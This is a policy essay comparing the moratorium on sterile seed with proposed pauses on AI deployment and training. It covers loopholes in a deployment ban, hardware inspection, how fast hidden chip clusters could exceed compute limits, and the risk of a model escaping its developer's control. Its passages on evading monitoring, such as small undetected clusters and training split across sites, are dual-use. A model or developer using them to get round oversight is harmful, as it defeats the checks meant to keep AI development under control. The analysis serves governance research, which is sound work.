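Suppose Congress forbids developers to deploy any new frontier model for twelve months, and borrows the definitions in New York's law. A developer finishes a new model, A, on the day the rule takes effect, and normally finishes a better one every four months. (The dates and the pace are invented.) It can't sell access to A or publish its weights, but it can still do the following:

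- It can use A to write its software, run its experiments and help build its successors.
- It can give A to outsiders whose main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. The definition of "deploy" excludes them, and it sets no limit on their number.
- It can sell A's work instead of access to A. A customer who buys a finished program or a list of drug candidates arguably hasn't received the model.
- It can use A's answers to train a smaller model, a method called distillation, and release that. New York's original act counted models distilled from a frontier model as frontier models, but Cooley reports that the amendments removed this provision. The smaller model is exempt if its own training stays below 10²⁶ operations.

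By the end of the year the developer has also finished B, C and D. The public still has the model from before A, plus whatever the developer has distilled, while the developer's own staff are using D. When the rule expires, the developer can release all the improvements at once. Finke similarly argues that developers who expect a temporary limit on training to lapse can spend the time preparing for its end.

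The rule would still keep criminals from using A directly and give defenders a year to prepare for it. It would do much less to protect against a model that escapes its developer's control, because the developer would be running A, B, C and D the whole time. Congress could close some of the gaps by covering extensive internal use and distilled models, and by replacing the twelve-month delay with a test that a model must pass. Each change would cost developers more and give them more reason to fight the bill.

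### Which conditions hold

| Condition in the seed case | For a pause on AI deployment in late 2026 | Could law supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| The product was not ready to sell | Fails for existing and finished models; holds for models nobody has trained | No, though legislators could act before the next models exist |
| Many expected to lose, and buyers gained little | Half holds: opposition is widespread, but users gain | No |
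| Sellers needed approval | Fails in the United States and the EU; partly holds in China | Yes |
| The existing text was hard to change | Fails, because there is no halt to protect | Yes, by making refusal the default, with no end date |
| A few firms had reputations to protect | Holds for the best-known developers, less so for obscure ones and anonymous leakers | Partly, by enforcing promises |
| Companies had substitutes | Holds, but one of the main substitutes is internal use | Not needed |
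| No state expected a military advantage | Fails, but matters less here, since an army can use a model that the public can't | No |

The sixth condition works differently for AI. Seed companies could rely on hybrids and patents without anyone planting a sterile seed. AI developers would accept a release pause more easily if they could still use their models internally and make restricted sales, but both involve running the same models that the pause is meant to hold back. A pause that companies readily accept would therefore probably still allow internal use.

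Prior approval is the most important condition that law could supply, and it would be easiest to introduce for models that nobody has trained yet. Legislators' position would then most resemble that of the parties in Nairobi, who refused a product before anyone had it. But legislators would have much less time than those parties did, because developers release new frontier models several times a year.

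## What carries over to a pause on AI training

When the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity adopted paragraph 23, they did not restrict laboratory research and even asked for more of it. A company could still have grown the first working sterile cotton plant in a greenhouse without going against their advice. The decision is therefore no precedent for a training pause, which would halt the creation of a technology.

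Research on gene switches continued, and Corteva's scientists published a better switch in June 2026. Brazil came closest to banning the creation of terminator seeds, since its 2005 law has no stated exception for greenhouse research, but that law applies only in Brazil.

Other treaties offer limited precedent for a pause. Scher and colleagues, whose draft treaty would ban large training runs, cite the protocol on blinding laser weapons as a case of governments acting early against a new technology. But its members promised only not to use or transfer the lasers, and may still develop them. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 does ban development, which makes it a clear legal precedent for halting the creation of a technology. However, it has no inspectors, and Finke notes that the Russian president Boris Yeltsin later admitted a secret violation.

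Some of the conditions behind the seed halt suit a training pause better than a deployment pause. Users would lose nothing on the first day of a training pause, because they can't yet be using models that haven't been trained. Few companies can afford a frontier training run. Those companies could keep selling their existing models as a substitute, and these would stay competitive for longer if every rival faced the same limit.

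Other conditions that helped the seed moratorium hold are missing for AI. A company in the United States or the European Union can start a training run without anyone's approval. Reputation is also a weaker restraint, since customers have nothing to object to until the company releases something. The two biggest differences are that sterile seed gave no state an advantage over its rivals, and that hardly anyone had to check whether the seed moratorium was holding.

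### What more capable models are worth

Monsanto could give up sterile seed partly because patents, contracts and hybrids already protected many of its sales. More capable AI has no equivalent substitute, because buyers and governments want the capability itself.

AI companies are spending as if the next models will be very valuable. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, reports in *Our latest work* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. That is more than six times what Monsanto paid for Delta and Pine Land. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion. Much of this equipment would keep some value under a training pause, because the same chips can run existing models. But Barnett expects large investments to rest on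 the assumption that AI will keep improving, which gives investors a reason to oppose a pause.

Rivalry with other countries gives governments a further motive. Barnett and Scher describe a possible American national project to turn a lead in AI into a decisive advantage over other countries. Their description draws partly on earlier writing by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who has since called for a slowdown. In November, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay involved in major military decisions, though neither side explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The agreement covers how armies use AI and does not stop either country from building more capable systems.

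These expectations could change. A government that thought a superintelligence would escape its makers' control would gain nothing by building it first. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government values a lead over its rivals at 50 points, a mutual halt at zero, and an uncontrolled AI at minus 1,000. If it sees a 1 percent chance of losing control, it expects to gain about 40 points by breaking the halt. At 10 percent it expects to lose 55, so it would keep the halt without anyone forcing it to. It would expect to break even at just under 5 percent.

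Fear alone may not stop the government from racing, however. If it suspects that a rival is training in secret, it will expect the danger to arrive whether or not it joins in, and holding back would also risk defeat. It might then race even at 10 percent. Verification therefore matters to both frightened and confident governments.

There are some signs that political and industry leaders fear the risks of AI. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reports that concern about catastrophic risk had put AI first on the agenda for Trump and Xi's September meeting. Finke adds that at the 2026 World Economic Forum the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind favoured a slower pace but doubted that an international agreement was feasible.

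Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity, while Xi said that AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). The name of their "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is misleading. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, and the Chinese government's statement calls the talks an AI dialogue.

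### How inspectors would check a training limit

The parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity set up no verification for the moratorium on terminator seeds, and it needed little, because farmers who tried to replant sterile seed would have noticed. No similar group would notice a training run, because it can take place inside one building and the owner can use the result without telling anyone.

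Most proposals for a pause would have inspectors check the hardware, because a training run large enough to cross a compute threshold needs many chips, a building to house them and electricity to run them, all of which are easier to observe than software.

Scher and colleagues report that two or three companies dominate the supply of the special memory that AI chips need, and that probably only two or three plants can make most of the processors. Monitors could track new chips from those plants. Chips already sold are harder to find, so governments would search sales records, require owners to report their chips, and interview the technicians who build data centres. Member countries would update their chip registers every 90 days and count broken chips as working until inspectors certified their destruction.

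Large data centres can be detected by their size and electricity use. Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 chips is hard to hide and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure whether agencies could find one with 1,000, and expect detection to become quite difficult below 100.

Inspectors would also have to distinguish training from running existing models, which would still be allowed. Chips exchange far more data with each other during training than when running a model, so a data centre with slow enough cables between its chips can run a model but not train a large one. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure power and heat, and repeat a sample of the work that the owner has declared. If they still could not rule out training, the owner would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would confirm that they stayed off.

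None of this is ready for use between rivals. Chips that could securely report on their own activity might take two to five years to develop, so at first inspectors would have to work on site. Some of those sites belong to armies and intelligence agencies. The draft would allow less intrusive checks at sensitive sites. That would give each side an obvious place to hide a project, and Scher and colleagues admit it could also make the agreement look unfair.

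### How long a forbidden run would take

The draft treaty would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations and uses Nvidia's H100 chip as its reference for measuring hardware. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, and about twice as many at the 8-bit precision that some developers use for training. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Scher and colleagues assume that chips run at 8-bit precision and reach half their maximum speed, which again gives an effective rate of about 989 trillion operations a second.

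Sixteen such chips, the most that anyone could keep unmonitored, perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At that rate, they would take 63 million seconds, or two years, to perform 10²⁴ operations. The table applies the same calculation to larger clusters and to a limit of 10²⁶ operations, the figure in the three American state laws. It assumes 1.4 kilowatts of power per chip, including cooling and other equipment.

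| Number of H100s | Power needed | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 22 kilowatts | 2 years | 200 years |
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 3 hours | 12 days |

The times for the largest clusters are too short, because developers waste more capacity when they split a run among more chips. Even so, a large data centre could break the limit within days. Quarterly inspections would be useless there, since 10,000 chips could finish more than 70 forbidden runs between updates of the register. The draft therefore provides for continuous monitoring.

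The row for 1,000 chips is the most worrying. The cluster would cost roughly $31 million at 2025 prices, which many companies and nearly any government could afford. It would use about as much power as one or two large office buildings, and Scher and colleagues aren't sure anyone would find a cluster that size. It could still exceed the limit in under two weeks.

The same hidden cluster would need more than three years to reach a limit of 10²⁶ operations, and a developer who wanted to finish sooner would have to build a site large enough for intelligence agencies to notice. A higher limit is easier to verify but lets developers train more capable models. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit, accepting that violations would be harder to find.

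### Why a training limit wears out

Paragraph 23 covers seed based on what its gene switches do, so it applies however well those switches work. The technology has also changed slowly. Corteva's scientists did not publish a practical replacement for the antibiotic trigger until 28 years after the first patent, and regulators could apply the same paragraph to both triggers.

A compute threshold is only a proxy for what a model can do, and developers keep getting more ability from the same computation. To keep the same assurance, governments would have to lower the 16-chip limit as fast as methods improve. Barnett cites rates of improvement from threefold to sixtyfold a year. The limit would reach a single chip in about two and a half years at the slowest rate and in eight months at the fastest. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the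 design used in modern language models, alone reduced the computation needed about sevenfold.

The draft treaty's restrictions on research are meant to slow the discovery of training methods that need less computation. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes that an expert panel lower the compute threshold whenever a model reaches a known test score with less computation than before. That seems sensible, but the panel could act only after somebody had found the more efficient method.

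Lowering the threshold would also be a political decision. Under the draft, the head of the technical body could lower it immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep it. The CBD's consensus practice protects paragraph 23 because the paragraph does not need updating to keep working. A deadlock over a compute limit, however, would leave the old threshold in place even as it became less effective.

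The cost of running models is also falling, though estimates of how fast vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an Epoch AI finding that the price of a given level of performance may be falling by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year, depending on the level. It also cites a study in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems but only about threefold on another.

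Lower costs for running a model don't on their own help anyone break a training limit, but they let more people run the models that already exist. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier. If a developer publishes a dangerous model before a pause begins, people may soon be able to run something equally capable at home.

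### The Closing Window

In August 2026, Barnett set out fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and judged how easily they could recover from each.

| Barnett's judgement | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | 4 | AI companies gain political influence; states refuse inspection |
| Difficult to reverse | 6 | Chips spread beyond tracking; society comes to depend on AI |
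| Almost impossible to reverse | 5 | Methods keep improving; somebody trains or releases a catastrophically dangerous model |

Several of these problems make others worse. For example, if governments lose track of chips, better methods become more dangerous because there is more unmonitored hardware to use them on. Developers are also learning to spread one training run over many separate sites, which could let them combine clusters that are each small enough to escape monitoring.

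A trained model is particularly hard to take back. Barnett puts the weights of leading open models at around one terabyte, which would fit on a portable drive. Developers also routinely make many copies during training, which is one reason they could not prove that they had deleted every copy.

Barnett concedes that nobody can identify the point of no return on any of these paths, and recommends acting early for that reason. This is reasonable, but if nobody can see such points coming, some may already have passed. Scher and colleagues wrote that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much, which is partly why they would let people keep running them. Developers have released much stronger models since, so that judgement needs reassessing before anyone relies on it.

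Barnett's immediate recommendations are modest and stop short of a pause. Governments would find out where AI chips are, require new chips to report their location, and steer small buyers towards renting computing power instead of owning it. They would also try to keep chip-making concentrated and learn more about what developers are training. A government that doubts the case for a pause might still want this information, though location reporting and limits on who can own chips would give it more control over private computing.

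### A major power outside the agreement

The seed halt could survive without the United States partly because the technology's owners wanted customers in countries that had joined the treaty. A major AI power outside a training agreement wouldn't depend on foreign buyers in the same way, because it could use a new model in its own companies, laboratories and army.

A single country that stays out could make the agreement pointless. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would catch up, probably in a couple of years. The draft treaty would address this mainly by denying chips to countries that stay out.

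How well this would work depends on the country. Most countries cannot make advanced AI chips and would soon fall behind. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in chip supply as the United States, but China is building its own supply chain. The United States would be the hardest to pressure because its data centres already hold most of the world's AI chips.

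The United States is not a party to the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD), and an agreement to pause AI training without it would leave out the country that matters most. It could stay out of an AI treaty for much the same reason it stayed out of the CBD, since ratification needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate. Presidents can make other kinds of agreement without the Senate, but a successor can usually drop them.

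Members could also threaten to disrupt an outsider's project by force, as the draft allows. That might deter a small country, but threatening a nuclear power could start the kind of war the agreement is partly meant to prevent.

### How a halt would end

The parties to the CBD set no end date for the seed moratorium and named nobody to decide when the evidence was good enough to lift it. This caused little trouble, because few people were waiting for the seeds. Under a halt on AI training, companies and governments would immediately start asking for a way to end it.

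Finke looked at how earlier agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer can end. None of them names a goal that would end the agreement once its members reached it. Their clauses on ending mostly cover a country that wants to leave while the problem remains. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in this way in 2002, and North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, though many members don't recognise the withdrawal.

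Finke thinks nobody can yet write good conditions for ending a limit on AI. An expert panel might judge whether development had become safe, but governments could disagree with it. A long period without AI accidents would be easy to observe but would prove little, because the dangerous models would not exist yet. Members could let a single international project resume first, although it might become more powerful than any of the countries that set it up. Finke therefore recommends starting the limit now and writing the conditions for relaxing it later.

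| | Seed halt | Finke's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Length | No end date | Five years, with a possible two-year extension |
| Conditions for relaxing it | Scientific data and assessments, with no thresholds | A new organisation proposes them and the members must agree |
| If members can't agree | The halt continues | They can extend it or let it end |
| Leaving early | No procedure, since the text is only advice | Four months' notice, after extraordinary events |

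The most important difference is in the third row. Under paragraph 23, a country that wants the halt to end has to persuade all the others, whereas under Finke's plan, a country that wants it to continue has to persuade the others after five years, or seven at most. Finke's plan is therefore easier to join, because no government risks being stuck in it, but the halt is much less likely to last. Scher and colleagues think a halt might need to last decades.

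Finke bases the four months' notice on construction times. The fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre is about four months, so a member that saw an outsider start building would have time to leave and stay ahead. This makes sense if members have to build too. But a member that already has 100,000 idle or lightly used chips could exceed the draft treaty's limit within days of leaving, and the others would have to prepare for that as soon as it gave notice.

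### Why some authors prefer arms control as a model

People who design training limits have mostly looked to arms control. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These researchers often choose the nuclear analogy for the scale of the possible harm, but it also fits the problem of cheating better than the seed moratorium does. The United States and the Soviet Union each had a strong reason to break their agreements and did not trust each other, yet they allowed inspections.

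Arms control also offers precedents for practical problems that never came up with seeds, such as monitoring facilities and setting numerical limits. Scher and colleagues point out that inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years of START, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, using over 1,400 cameras. In 1974, governments agreed to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

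Chemical weapons are in some ways a closer match, because private companies make many of the ingredients. After the United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress passed a law in 1998 requiring American companies to comply. Al Ramiah and colleagues use as models that convention, the nuclear treaty, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which countries coordinate export controls on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses. They want to control the supply of chips so tightly that dangerous training becomes technically infeasible as well as illegal.

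The comparison with nuclear weapons fails in other ways too. Chips emit no detectable radiation, and model weights, unlike uranium, can be stolen by copying. AI changes faster than nuclear weapons did, and private companies lead its development, whereas governments controlled nuclear weapons early on. Nuclear treaties have also failed in ways that an AI halt might not survive. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty or after leaving it, and Scher and colleagues think even one superintelligence would be too many.

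Politics may be a bigger obstacle than technology. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put an international body in control of dangerous nuclear work. A study that Hatz reviews concludes that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the weapons from spreading. The same study predicts no broad agreement on AI until the major powers share an idea of what a stable balance would look like.
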